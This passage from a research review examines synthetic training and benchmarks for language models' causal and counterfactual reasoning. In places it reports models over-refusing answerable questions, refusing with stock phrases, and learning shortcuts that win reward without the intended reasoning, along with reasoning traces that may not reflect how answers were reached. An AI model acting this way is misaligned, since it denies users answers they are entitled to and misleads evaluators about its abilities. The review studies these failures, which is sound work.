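This result supports the case for synthetic training, because prediction is one of the steps models practise in it. At least for models from 2024, it also counts against the critics' claim that the rest is easy once a solver has the right structure. However, a CLadder question states its causal relations in the text, and extracting them is much easier than discovering relations that nobody has written down. A graph drawn from a news article also repeats any mistakes the journalist made about causes.

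Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, went further and had a language model write a new probabilistic program for each situation, in this case sports events such as a canoe race. The language model first translates the observations and questions into code. It then adds relevant background knowledge, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which variables depend on which. Finally, it writes the full program, and ordinary software calculates the answers. The language model proposes several versions at each stage and keeps the one it rates highest.

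This comes closer to what answering the aspirin question requires, because the system chooses the variables as well as the equations. In the hardest of three experiments, the stories included new details that members of the public made up, so the researchers could not have prepared a program in advance. The system's answers matched people's judgments more closely than a language model's answers did when it worked alone.

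But Wong and colleagues wanted to explain how people think, so they compared the system's answers with people's answers rather than the truth. A program that shared a common human mistake would score well. The experiments also did not test counterfactuals, because the questions were about athletes' abilities and the results of future matches. A program like this would give a definite answer to a counterfactual question, but the answer would depend on how the language model had arranged the noise in the program.

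For the lockdown question, a language model could find the Imperial model, the criticisms by Wood and Wit, and the simpler calculation by Arnold and colleagues, and turn any of them into a working program. Background knowledge would rule out many absurd models, but these three would remain, and the language model would have to choose between them or combine them. Nobody could check its choice against the alternative March 2020, because there is no record of it.

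### Questions that need less than the full model

Another reply is that people can often manage without a complete causal model. A doctor deciding whether to treat a new patient doesn't need to know whether they are in world A or world B. In both worlds the patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without treatment, so the doctor can decide based on cost and side effects.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, think that doctors should always decide this way, and call a counterfactual approach proposed by Pearl and others "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, explain one danger. If the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactuals will generally let more people die than one based on the results of treatment.

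Suppose a drug would save ten patients in every hundred and kill six who would otherwise have lived. Giving it to everyone would save four lives on balance. A policymaker who considers a death caused by the drug twice as bad as a death it could have prevented would withhold it, and four more patients in every hundred would die. A trial would show the net gain of four, but not whether the drug had saved ten and killed six or saved four and killed nobody.

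The two approaches can agree in practice. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, part of a later exchange with Pearl and his co-author Mueller, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) derive a general result that counterfactual analyses and analyses based only on experiments will agree about harm. They conclude that supporters and opponents of counterfactuals will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

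Even a question about the past may not need the full model. If 90% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients recover in a trial, then at most one in nine of the treated patients who recovered would have recovered without treatment. This bound holds however the noise is arranged, and it may be precise enough for a doctor or a court. But in worlds A and B, the same reasoning allows any answer from 0 to 1.

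This reply makes the critics' objection less important for everyday decisions, but it also weakens the case for training on counterfactuals. Where average effects are enough, a model needs only the second level of the ladder, and developers can check its answers against trials. If the model relies on ordinary records, it also needs a causal graph that shows whether a hidden common cause influenced who received the treatment. Trials would settle the woman's question about her own headache only if they left a narrow range of possible answers.

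## The case for teaching models to recognise when a counterfactual is undetermined

If a trial leaves the woman's question about her headache open, an AI system can still truthfully tell her so, and mathematics is enough to check that claim. Synthetic worlds could therefore serve the more modest purpose of teaching models to recognise open questions. The generator can compute whether the information in a question determines the answer, so training can reward a model for saying that the answer is open, or for naming the assumption it depends on.

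### Making a question that has no single answer

The safest method is to build two worlds that agree on everything the model will see but differ in the answer. The gardener's plant is an example. Suppose the question gives only the chance of watering (50%), the survival rates with and without water (80% and 40%) and the fact that this plant is alive. The chance that it would have survived without water is 0.6 if separate coins decide survival with and without water, and two thirds if a single random number decides both. The generator can therefore mark "cannot be determined" as correct.

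It can also recognise more informative answers. Let b be the share of plants that would survive both with and without water. Given the two survival rates, b must lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Unwatered plants that survived make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of all plants, and watered plants that would have survived anyway make up 0.5 × b. Living plants make up 0.6 of the total, so the probability that a living plant would have survived without water is (0.2 + 0.5b) / 0.6, which is between one half and two thirds. A model could give that range, or it could answer "two thirds, provided that water never kills a plant that would have lived without it".

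A designer could ask the model to prove that a counterfactual is undetermined by writing out two worlds that both reproduce the stated facts but give different answers. Ordinary software can check both conditions. This would also work for real questions, because the check needs only the facts in the question and no record of what would have happened.

Another method is to take a solvable question and delete facts it needs. Chen and colleagues did this for one of CauGym's test sets, removing two necessary conditions from each question. In their example, a student with poor attendance lacks leadership skills, and the model has to give an upper bound on the probability that excellent attendance would have made those skills strong. The original question gives three probabilities, but the altered one keeps only the first, that 67.51% of students with excellent attendance have strong skills.

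Deleting figures from a question requires care, as this example shows. With all three figures, the standard formula gives (0.6751 − 0.4349) / 0.1426, or about 1.68, so the upper bound is 1, because no probability exceeds 1. But 1 is also the best upper bound from the single remaining figure. A model that answered 1 to the altered question would have a good case, but the marking scheme would count it wrong.

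People also misjudge these questions. In one CLadder question, "jyka" affects "yupt", "yupt" affects "kwox", and the probability of kwox is 3% with or without jyka. The task is to say whether jyka makes kwox more likely through yupt. CLadder's answer, "no", is right, because the only listed route from jyka to kwox runs through yupt and the total effect is zero. Dai and colleagues print this question as an example of one with too little information because it gives no probabilities for yupt, but the answer doesn't depend on them. Errors like this are a good reason to leave the labelling to software. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) use two programs to work out from the graph whether a quantity is identifiable.

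### A score that punishes both bluffing and excessive caution

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, only 50 of which have a determined answer. A right response earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Declining to answer is right on the undetermined questions and wrong on the others.

| Strategy | 50 determined questions | 50 undetermined questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess yes or no every time | 0 | −50 | −50 |
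| Calculate perfectly but never decline | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Always decline | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Respond correctly to 40 of each kind | +30 | +30 | +60 |

The balance between determined and undetermined questions matters as much as the points given for each answer. If 90 of the 100 questions were determined, a model that calculated perfectly but never declined to answer would score 80. A designer can avoid this by including equal numbers of each kind, or by scoring each kind separately and averaging the two scores.

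The points can also reflect how much harm a mistake would do. Under the rule above, a model that knows what the answer would be, if there is one, should give it whenever it thinks the question is more than 50% likely to be determined. If the model lost 3 points instead of 1 for answering an undetermined question, it should answer only when that probability is above two thirds, and a court might want a higher threshold still.

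If every refusal is rewarded equally, a model can learn to refuse with a stock phrase. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 5,147 short cases in which a model must justify any refusal. It has to identify what threatens the conclusion, such as a hidden common cause, say what information would settle the question, and decline to endorse the claim until it has that information. A model gets no credit for saying only "more research is needed". For counterfactuals, the paper adds the label "conditional" to "valid" and "invalid" to cover cases such as a mediated effect, where the answer depends on whether the intermediate step stays fixed. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) has a similar category, for which a good response states its assumptions or asks for the missing information.

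### How often current models answer when they should not

Leban and colleagues built CausalDS to test AI systems rather than train them, though their generator can produce unlimited new questions. Each question comes with a story about a hidden causal model, and often with a table of data that the system can analyse by running code. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the subsoil affects both whether farmers irrigate and how much soil erodes, but nobody has measured it.

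Like the pharmacy's coupons, the subsidy can provide some information about farmers who irrigate because of the money, but not about those who would irrigate, or refuse to, regardless. The average effect over all farmers therefore can't be determined without a further assumption. On the realistic version of the exam, pass rates for problems with this structure ranged from 31.0% to 95.2%. An economist might well assume that irrigation has the same effect everywhere and give an estimate, but the exam accepts only an abstention. That rule seems about right unless the answer states its assumption openly, in which case it seems too strict.

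Leban and colleagues tested twelve models. All of them read the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, so their errors came later, in deciding what the graph allowed. On the realistic exam, Claude Opus 4.8 got every determined question with a discrete answer right but scored 60.4% on abstaining at the right times. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.8% on abstention, and the other eleven models scored between 29.1% and 72.5%. That exam has only 16 undetermined questions, so one question moves a score by about six points. On the harder exam, which has over 50, Astra scored 99.4% and the others between 35.2% and 84.1%.

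GPT-5.5 was also too cautious on the harder exam. It declined about 11 questions that had an answer, and answered about 7 without grounds. A test with only undetermined questions would not have revealed the unnecessary refusals, which were the more common error.

The exam's counterfactual questions are about averages, such as the effect of a treatment on the people who received it. On the harder exam, Astra's abstention score for these questions was 98.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 46.9%. Questions about a single person are usually even less determined, and CausalDS does not include them.

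### What training has achieved so far

Chen and colleagues gave the missing-information test to each version of their model. PPO and GRPO train the model on its own fresh attempts, whereas DPO and KTO use a fixed collection of good and bad answers.

| Training | Missing information recognised |
|---|---|
| Short initial round of SFT only | 51.9% |
| Further SFT | 54.4% |
| DPO | 55.3% |
| KTO | 56.6% |
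| PPO | 78.2% |
| GRPO | 86.5% |

The GRPO model improved at recognising when information was missing, which is encouraging because all its training questions had answers. But the prompt told every model to reply "LACK_CONDITION" if the information was insufficient, which strongly hinted that it might be. Every test question also lacked necessary information, so a model that always gave this reply would have scored 100%.

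Another of Chen's results adds to the doubt. A version of the GRPO model trained only on questions with meaningful variable names scored 88.7% on missing information, slightly more than the main model. But it scored only 52.7% on questions that did not name the quantity to calculate, where the main model did far better. A model can apparently recognise missing information in this test without a good grasp of the problem. Mixing in the original, complete questions under the same prompt would have been a simple test of whether the models could tell them from the incomplete ones.

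CauGym also contains questions whose correct answer is a bound. One type asks for the probability of necessity, which in the aspirin case is the probability that the headache would have continued without the tablet, given that she took it and recovered. The GRPO model scored 92.8% on these questions, compared with 45% for OpenAI's o3. Most of the improvement came from the short initial round of SFT, which raised the score from 1.4% to 78.8%. Such a fast rise suggests that the model mainly needed to learn which formula and answer format to use. Even so, a model that has learned to report a bound can give one instead of a falsely certain answer or no answer.

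Dai and colleagues trained three models directly on identification. In each UniCo identifiability question, the model gets a causal graph and must judge whether ordinary records could determine the effect of one variable on another. The training set had 1,500 of these questions, and accuracy on 300 test questions rose for all three models.

| Model | Before UniCo training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 83.7% |
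| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 79.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 52.2% | 73.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the untrained models showed almost no ability on this task. Without UniCo training, the much larger Qwen3-32B scored 71.9%, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 36% on a sample. A yes-or-no score can rise partly because a model learns which answer is more common, so separate scores for each answer would be more informative. Still, these results are the clearest evidence that models can learn to judge identification from examples.

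UniCo's training set teaches a model to recognise when a question about an intervention, the second level of the causal ladder, is undetermined. But its counterfactual questions, on the third level, always require a single figure, even when the stated probabilities allow a range, as in the symbolic plant problem. The training therefore rewards the model for ignoring that the answer is undetermined. Dai and colleagues could fix this by stating how the noise is arranged or by accepting the range as an answer.

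Talupula and Sharma built warnings into their PFN for industrial sensors, a network that works with data tables. For each pair of variables, it estimates the effect and gives the probability that there is no effect, the strength of any hidden confounding and the probability that the data can identify the effect. It also classifies the causal structure. The generator supplies the correct values during training.

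On new worlds from the same generator, the network was right 94% of the time about whether there was an effect. Always reporting an effect would have scored about 60%, since about 40% of the worlds had none. The network learned to detect the absence of an effect only after Talupula and Sharma added worlds with neither an effect nor confounding. It classified the structure correctly 68% of the time. Always answering "confounded" would score about 50%, because half of the worlds count as confounded in their scheme, so this is a stronger baseline than the 25% they give for random guessing.

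Talupula and Sharma's evaluation does not cover the identifiability signal, which they call a learned proxy and recommend for screening, not for high-stakes decisions. A language model that receives the graph can work out whether an effect is identifiable, but a network that receives only the table has to rely on its mix of training worlds, as in the pharmacy example.

### A missing number and an unlisted cause

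Critics can object that these tests are much easier than real life. CauGym and UniCo questions begin by describing a self-contained world, so the only information that can be missing is something the question requires. CausalDS includes hidden causes but names them in its stories, whereas a doctor isn't told which cause is missing from the hospital's records.

One CaLM question shows how much the two problems can differ. It lists arrows from education to job title, from education to salary, and from income to job title, and gives the chance of a low job title for people with high and low incomes. The model must then say how a change of income would have affected those with high incomes. Dai and colleagues call this unanswerable because education affects both income and job title. But no arrow runs from education to income, so in the question's closed world education doesn't affect income,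 and the two given figures are enough. They seem to have read "salary" and "income" as the same thing, as almost anyone would in real life. Strict training on such questions would reward a model for ignoring the knowledge that reveals the confounder.

The best reply is that a model only has to recognise whether anything rules out a confounder, not identify the particular one. A designer could train this with pairs of questions about the pharmacy's records that leave out the self-contained opening and any mention of how bad the colds were. In one question, customers decided for themselves whether to take the remedy, so its effect is undetermined. The other has the same figures but adds that the pharmacist tossed a coin for each customer to decide who took it, so the average effect is 20 percentage points. Looking for a gap in the numbers wouldn't help the model tell the questions apart. It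 would have to learn why the coin matters, a lesson that applies equally to real records.

A model that followed this rule strictly would decline to answer nearly every real counterfactual, including Holland's example of the light switch. Some assumptions are safe enough to act on, but synthetic worlds can't teach a model which ones, because the generator's settings determine how often hidden causes matter there. That judgement has to come from knowledge of the subject. A conditional answer at least shows the user where that knowledge is needed. For example, the answer could be that the remedy raised the chance of a quick recovery by 20 points if people with mild colds were no more likely to take it, and by less if they were. Someone who works at the pharmacy may know which is true. None of these studies tested whether a model trained on undetermined questions would raise such a condition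 unprompted in a real case.

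## Whether trained models learn the procedure or a shortcut

Training rewards a model for right answers, however it reaches them. The model may learn the procedure of abduction, intervention and prediction, or it may learn a shortcut that gives right answers in the training worlds without the intended causal reasoning. Supporters and critics of synthetic training disagree about how much each contributes to the gain in test scores. The procedure works wherever the causal model is known, but a shortcut that relies on a pattern in how the training worlds were generated can't be expected to work elsewhere.

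### Questions that are easier than they look

Suppose the gardener knows only that her neighbour had set a reminder to water the plant. How likely is it that the plant would have survived if the neighbour had not watered it? The reminder could affect the plant only through the watering, so it gives no information about how the plant would cope without water. The solver can therefore answer this counterfactual question without abduction, by giving the 40% survival rate without water that the problem already states.

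The table compares this question with three others. It gives the probability that the plant would have survived without water, both when the noise comes from separate coins for watered and unwatered plants and when it comes from a single random number.

| What the gardener knows | Separate coins | Single random number |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour had set a reminder | 40% | 40% |
| The plant is alive | 60% | 67% |
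| The neighbour watered the plant and it lived | 40% | 50% |
| The neighbour watered the plant and it died | 40% | 0% |

A solver that ignores the evidence and always answers 40% gets the first row right under both arrangements. With separate coins it also gets the last two rows right, because the wet coin determined what happened and the dry coin is independent of it. This is unrealistic for plants, since it means that one that died even with water would still have had a 40% chance of surviving without it. RLCausal and UniCo both use separate coins. In their larger worlds the actual outcome can still carry information about other variables, but a model trained there could easily learn to give too little weight to what actually happened.

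Dai and colleagues searched UniCo for collapsed questions, which they call "causally naive". They count a counterfactual question as naive if, for example, the treatment could not have affected any of the evidence, as with the reminder. An intervention question is naive if observing the treatment gives the same answer as imposing it, as when the pharmacist tosses a coin to decide who gets the cold remedy.

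Before filtering, 57.9% of UniCo's intervention and counterfactual questions collapsed in this way, and more than 70% did in seven of the twelve question types. Dai and colleagues discarded many of these questions, which cut the overall share to 37.9%. They had aimed for less than 30% in every type. The share stayed near 90% for two types, those on direct and indirect effects, because randomly drawn graphs seldom contain the structure that makes those questions hard.

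Collapsed questions are much easier for models. Among questions of the gardener's type, Qwen3-8B answered 44.0% of the collapsed ones correctly before causal training, but only 12.1% of the others. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the same amount of unfiltered data, its accuracy on UniCo was only 1.7 points lower than with filtered data, which suggests that the filter is not the main source of UniCo's gains. But many of the test questions are collapsed too, so the loss may be larger on the others.

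In the published results, training raised Qwen3-8B's score on questions of the gardener's type from 20.6% to 34.7%. Since 26.6% of these questions are naive, a model that answered all of those correctly and made no progress on the rest would score roughly 35%. The whole gain could therefore have come from the naive questions.

Another type of question is about how much a treatment changed the outcome for those who received it. The score on these questions rose from 20.9% to 55.3%, and 36.8% of them are naive. Even if the trained model got every naive question right, it must have answered at least 29% of the others correctly, compared with 6.0% before training, so it had clearly learned something beyond the easy cases.

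Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their check can miss shortcuts. Some questions describe a case where the treatment and the outcome both occurred, and ask whether the outcome would have failed to occur without the treatment. The check classifies none of them as naive. The third row of the table is one of these questions, but with separate coins its answer is just the survival rate without water.

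### Variances that give away the causal order

Researchers who develop methods for finding causal graphs ran into a similar problem earlier. Suppose hours of practice have a variance of 1, and exam marks equal twice the hours plus noise whose variance is also 1. The variance of the marks is then 4 × 1 + 1 = 5. If a third variable depends on marks by the same rule, its variance is 4 × 5 + 1 = 21. Sorting the three variables by variance therefore gives their causal order without any causal reasoning.

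Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that this happens in many simulated datasets. They defined varsortability as the fraction of directed paths in a graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means sorting the variables by variance gives the whole causal order. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in linear worlds with commonly used settings and above 0.71 in the non-linear worlds they examined.

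The researchers then wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to decide which earlier variables affect each later one. It performed as well as leading algorithms. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, those algorithms no longer recovered the causal graph. In real data, variance generally doesn't reveal causal order, because the units are arbitrary. For example, recording practice time in minutes instead of hours multiplies its variance by 3,600 without changing the causal relationships.

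This variance shortcut can't explain gains on RLCausal or UniCo, because their variables take only two values and variance can't build up along a chain. It matters more for prior-data fitted networks, which learn from tables of numbers. If the designer's equations make variance grow from cause to effect, a network can lower its training loss by inferring the causal order from the variances. It may then misjudge real data, where the variances depend on the units chosen for each variable.

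Removing the pattern has proved difficult. Reisach and colleagues found that rescaling the finished data leaves a recognisable pattern in how the variables vary together. For example, R², the share of a variable's variance that the other variables can explain, also tends to follow the causal order. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) rescales each variable during generation, before it affects the next one, to remove both patterns. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) found that this works on sparse graphs but leaves a reversed R² pattern on denser ones, and that several other fixes also reverse a pattern instead of removing it. A model can use a reversed pattern as a shortcut just as well as the original one.

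Recent benchmarks still have the problem, though some now measure it. In *Composable Causality* (2026), a toolkit for data that change over time, varsortability averaged 0.93 before rescaling. Sorting by variance gave an F1 score of 0.93, close to the 0.99 of a dedicated algorithm. The toolkit now includes rescaled data and reports the shortcut's score for comparison. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) cites evidence that some real datasets are sortable too. Using variance would be sensible for such datasets, so what counts as a shortcut depends partly on what real data are like.

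### What reinforcement learning taught in RLCausal

RLCausal provides the most detailed evidence that trained models don't learn the procedure. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on one level of the ladder at a time, then tested them on all three levels. In RLVR training, the model reasoned in writing and made 32 attempts at each problem, while in SFT it learned to give the final probabilities without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the training and test questions came from the same level. It leaves out questions on which the evidence and the change make no measurable difference.

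| Model | Training | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | SFT | 36.0 | 56.4 | 10.7 |
| 3B | RLVR | 26.3 | 50.0 | 7.0 |
| 7B | SFT | 40.4 | 58.2 | 15.3 |
| 7B | RLVR | 57.4 | 90.4 | 13.6 |
| 32B | SFT | 48.0 | 69.8 | 18.1 |
| 32B | RLVR | 78.0 | 97.4 | 16.4 |

In models with 7 billion parameters or more, RLVR did much better than the other method on association and intervention. It did worse on counterfactuals at every size, although for the two larger models the gap was only 12 questions out of 712, which could easily be chance. More importantly, neither method worked well on counterfactuals.

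Intervention questions were easier than association questions, the reverse of the usual order on the ladder of causation. Lu and colleagues explain that the levels normally differ in the knowledge they require, and that a fully specified causal model removes this difference. The remaining difference is in calculation, and setting a variable to a value takes less work than inferring its causes from an observed value. The 97.4% score therefore measures skill at calculating the effects of actions in a known world.

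Training on counterfactual questions did not seem to teach the 32-billion-parameter model anything specific to counterfactuals. Its score on these questions was 11.0% before RLVR, 16.4% after RLVR on counterfactual questions, 16.6% after RLVR on intervention questions and 18.1% after RLVR on association questions. All three kinds of training probably improved the same general skills with probabilities.

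Lu and colleagues read some of the models' written solutions and found no attempt to build a twin network, or to infer the noise terms in any other way, before or after RLVR. They then repeated the training with instructions that explained how to build a twin network and use it to answer the question, but accuracy barely changed.

The filtered-out questions may explain why training had so little effect. Only 712 of the 8,000 counterfactual test questions passed the filter, and nothing indicates that the training questions were much different. On all 8,000, the 32-billion-parameter RLVR model scored 73.3% and the SFT model 59.2%. The RLVR model must therefore have answered about 79% of the filtered-out questions correctly, compared with 16% of the 712 that needed both the evidence and the change. If the training questions had a similar mix, the model earned most of its reward for correct answers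 on questions it could solve while skipping a step. The 73.3% score alone would have made the model appear to have learned counterfactual reasoning.

The smallest model learned a cruder shortcut. Before RLVR, it usually tried to add up probabilities over the other variables, but usually got the calculation wrong. After RLVR, about four in five of its solutions contained no such calculation, and many only stated an answer. Four times as much training made little difference.

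Lu and colleagues also tested the models on much simpler counterfactual problems from CLadder, with three or four variables and no randomness in how causes produce effects. The 32-billion-parameter RLVR model scored 99.7% and the SFT model 70.6%. They conclude that the hard part of RLCausal is inferring the noise and then summing over the possibilities. That is plausible, but the untrained model had already scored 99.0% with written reasoning, so RLVR had almost nothing to add. The example they print also needs no abduction, because the solver can look up the answer in a stated rule. The solver is given the rule for whether a room is dark and the value of one cause, and must work out what would follow from setting the other.

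### Parts of a world and changed rules

The models in RLCausal receive the whole causal model in the question. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested whether a language model can build a causal model from examples. The study generated worlds with known graphs and true-or-false variables, described many cases from each world in text, and fine-tuned models on the descriptions. It then tested the models on simple predictions and on association and intervention questions.

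The models learned individual mechanisms and could handle cases from a different distribution if training had included some examples from it. But they struggled to combine mechanisms into new causal chains, handle new kinds of scenario, and carry knowledge from one task to a related one. For example, a model might learn that rain makes a path wet and that a wet path is slippery, yet fail to predict that rain will make the path slippery. The study concludes that the models had learned local causal facts without forming an accurate causal model of the world.

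This is consistent with the earlier finding that a small network could learn transitivity and apply it to larger graphs, because every question in that experiment listed the arrows, whereas here the model had to recall them from training. To answer the headache question, a model likewise has to combine what it knows about aspirin, pain and sleep from separate pieces of text. The study did not test counterfactuals, which would also require abduction.

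Researchers were testing whether models had learned general procedures before anyone trained language models on synthetic counterfactuals. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of eleven tasks that language models did well. One was addition in base 9, where 35 + 46 is 82 instead of 81. Another was judging whether chess openings were legal if the knights and bishops had swapped places. Someone who understands carrying should be able to add in either base, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that a model has learned habits specific to the usual rules.

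GPT-4 and the other models tested usually did better than chance under the new rules, but consistently worse than under the familiar ones. Wu and colleagues also gave the models simple checks, such as asking which number comes next in base 9, to see whether they had understood the change. They call the tasks counterfactual because the rules differ from the usual ones, but the tasks don't involve working out what would have happened in a particular case. The models are long out of date. The paper's lasting contribution is its design, which keeps the procedure the same and changes whatever a habit would rely on.

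Models may rely on familiar variable names as a shortcut. *Caliper* (2026) replaced meaningful names with placeholders in existing causal benchmarks, keeping the causal structure and probabilities the same. Accuracy fell in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, including for recent leading models. A solver that follows the procedure should not need familiar names when the problem already supplies the causal model. In other problems, they can legitimately help, much as a doctor uses knowledge about drugs.

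### Why the studies disagree

Gains from training transfer from code to word problems, from nonsense worlds to medicine, and from UniCo to other researchers' tests, which suggests that models learn something general. RLCausal suggests that training does not always improve abduction. Model size explains only part of this difference. RLCausal's 3-billion-parameter model stopped calculating, while a model of the same size gained over 24 points on new nonsense worlds in Astorga's experiments.

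The difficulty of the first training problems is probably more important. RLVR can only strengthen solutions that a model already finds some of the time. Astorga and colleagues started with worlds of two variables, but RLCausal's models started with ten, had to get each probability right to within 0.01, and never attempted the method they needed. Lu and colleagues tried skipping problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solved and found no significant benefit, but this is different from starting with small worlds. The Qwen2.5 models are also two generations old. A stronger model might infer the noise without help, which RLVR could then reward.

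The two papers also use SFT differently. Vashishtha's SFT models learned to imitate worked solutions, while RLCausal's learned from final answers alone. To separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model by SFT on its own correct worked solutions.

| Training of the 7B model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
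|---|---|---|---|
| None, with written reasoning | 18.6 | 51.0 | 7.3 |
| SFT on answers only | 40.4 | 58.2 | 15.3 |
| SFT on its own correct solutions | 40.4 | 75.8 | 10.3 |
| RLVR | 57.4 | 90.4 | 13.6 |

Worked solutions account for about half of RLVR's lead on interventions and none of its lead on associations. On counterfactuals, the model that wrote down no reasoning scored best, so SFT's small advantage there is poor evidence that it learned a procedure. Lu and colleagues found that SFT models were often only roughly right, as one would expect of a model that had learned to estimate answers.

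Several of the studies use one language model to judge another's reasoning, which adds uncertainty to the evidence both for a learned procedure and for a shortcut. *Executable Counterfactuals* used OpenAI's o4-mini to grade planning, and UniCo's faithfulness tests used Gemini-3-flash to analyse reasoning. Lu and colleagues also used o4-mini, and its verdicts on reasoning errors matched one researcher's in 25 of 30 cases.

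With that much disagreement, small changes in the error rate are weak evidence of improvement. On counterfactual questions, the judge found derivation errors in 84% of the 32-billion-parameter model's solutions before RLVR and 78% afterwards, a difference of five solutions out of 80. The 7-billion-parameter model's fall from 40% to 16% on intervention questions is more convincing. The finding that the solutions lacked twin networks does not depend on the judge, since the researchers read those solutions themselves.

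Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also note that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. They show that some reported gains from RLVR shrink or disappear when the untrained model gets as many attempts as the trained one, or when researchers account for test questions the model had already seen. Unequal attempts and previously seen questions are less serious problems for RLCausal, which allows one answer per question and generates new worlds for its tests. The doubt about written reasoning applies to all of these studies, and the best way to address it is to find questions on which the procedure and the shortcut give different answers.

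### A test that would separate them

The plant table contains such questions. A researcher could train a model only on worlds with separate coins, then test it on worlds where a single random number determines survival, with the arrangement written out in code. When asked about the plant that died despite being watered, a model that infers the noise should conclude that it would certainly have died without water, while a model that has learned to ignore the outcome would still answer 40%.

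Each question should be paired with another that has the same numbers and almost the same wording but uses separate coins, so the correct answer is 40%. The model would earn credit only for getting both right. A model that always ignored the outcome would score zero, as would one that had learned to assume that watering never does harm. Other pairs could move the evidence from before the treatment to after it, or change the graph while keeping the observed frequencies the same.

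Tests also need to control for the names. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' performance on two collections of documents with the same structure, one about real people and places and the other with invented names. The models did better on the real one, and this advantage shrank but did not disappear when they could look up the documents. A causal version could present the same worlds once with medical terms and once with nonsense words, so that any difference in scores would measure how much familiar words help.

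Researchers should also report how a simple program that ignores the evidence scores on the same questions, as Reisach and colleagues did with sorting by variance. If a trained model scores no higher than this program, its score is no evidence of abduction.

The closest thing to such a test so far is how UniCo-trained models perform on *Executable Counterfactuals*. In those problems, the same hidden number affects both the actual and the altered result, so a model that ignores what happened will usually get the answer wrong. Qwen3-8B's score still rose by about 20 points after training on worlds with separate coins. This is good evidence that UniCo taught more than the shortcut in the plant table. Some of the gain may come from reading code better or doing arithmetic more carefully, and matched pairs would show how much.

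## What easy-to-hard and simulation-to-reality results imply

A model that passed those paired tests would have shown that it can infer the noise in a synthetic world, but nobody can give it the same test on a real headache. In other fields, AI systems trained on cases that were easy to check have succeeded on cases that were much harder to train on. Language models shown easy exam questions have done well on hard ones, and robots trained in simulators have worked in real laboratories. How much these results support a similar hope for counterfactuals depends on why the training transferred.

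### Training on easy questions

Easy-to-hard generalization means succeeding on hard questions after training only on easy ones. It matters because the hardest questions are also the hardest to label. Hase, Bansal and colleagues note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that PhD holders and students get as many as 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong, so paying experts doesn't guarantee a developer a reliable answer key.

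Hase and colleagues tested models on the same hard questions after they had seen hard examples, easy examples or none. They then calculated the "supervision gap recovered":

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is the accuracy on the hard questions. Suppose a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones. The easy examples recover 8 of the 10 points gained from the hard ones, or 80%.

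The main experiments used Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023, with eight or ten solved examples in its prompt. The questions covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia, and arithmetic word problems. Easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, but they recovered less when the jump in difficulty was larger. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% and third-grade science examples recovered 57%.

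Hase and colleagues think that the easy examples drew out knowledge the model already had, and do not conclude that it learned new skills. This limits what their result implies for counterfactual questions. During its initial training on text, a model may have read the answer to a college chemistry question, or everything needed to work it out. It has probably also read a lot about aspirin, and practice in synthetic worlds might help it use that knowledge. But no text records how this woman's headache would have developed without the tablet.

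Another of their results is more encouraging. On the high-school and college questions, training on easy examples gave better results on hard questions than training on hard examples did when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. A developer faces a similar trade-off when choosing between calculated answers about synthetic worlds and unreliable expert opinions about real cases, though the gap between a synthetic world and a hospital is larger than the gap between high-school and college questions.

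Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, started from the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty and supplied solutions only for levels 1 to 3. They used these levels to train an evaluator, a second model that judges whether each step of a solution is correct. They then applied the evaluator to problems from all five levels, either to weight the votes among a model's many attempts at a problem or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

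A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test using weighted voting over 1,024 attempts per problem. A model of the same size had solved 46.0% using a plain majority vote over 256 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning solved 34.0%, slightly more than the 33.0% of an earlier system trained on all five difficulty levels.

The reinforcement-learning gain came almost entirely from the easier problems. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5, equivalent to 23 more easy problems solved and 3 more hard ones. With one training method, adding hard problems that only the evaluator had graded made results worse. A model trained on all levels scored 10.7% on the hard problems, compared with 16.0% for a model trained only on easy ones.

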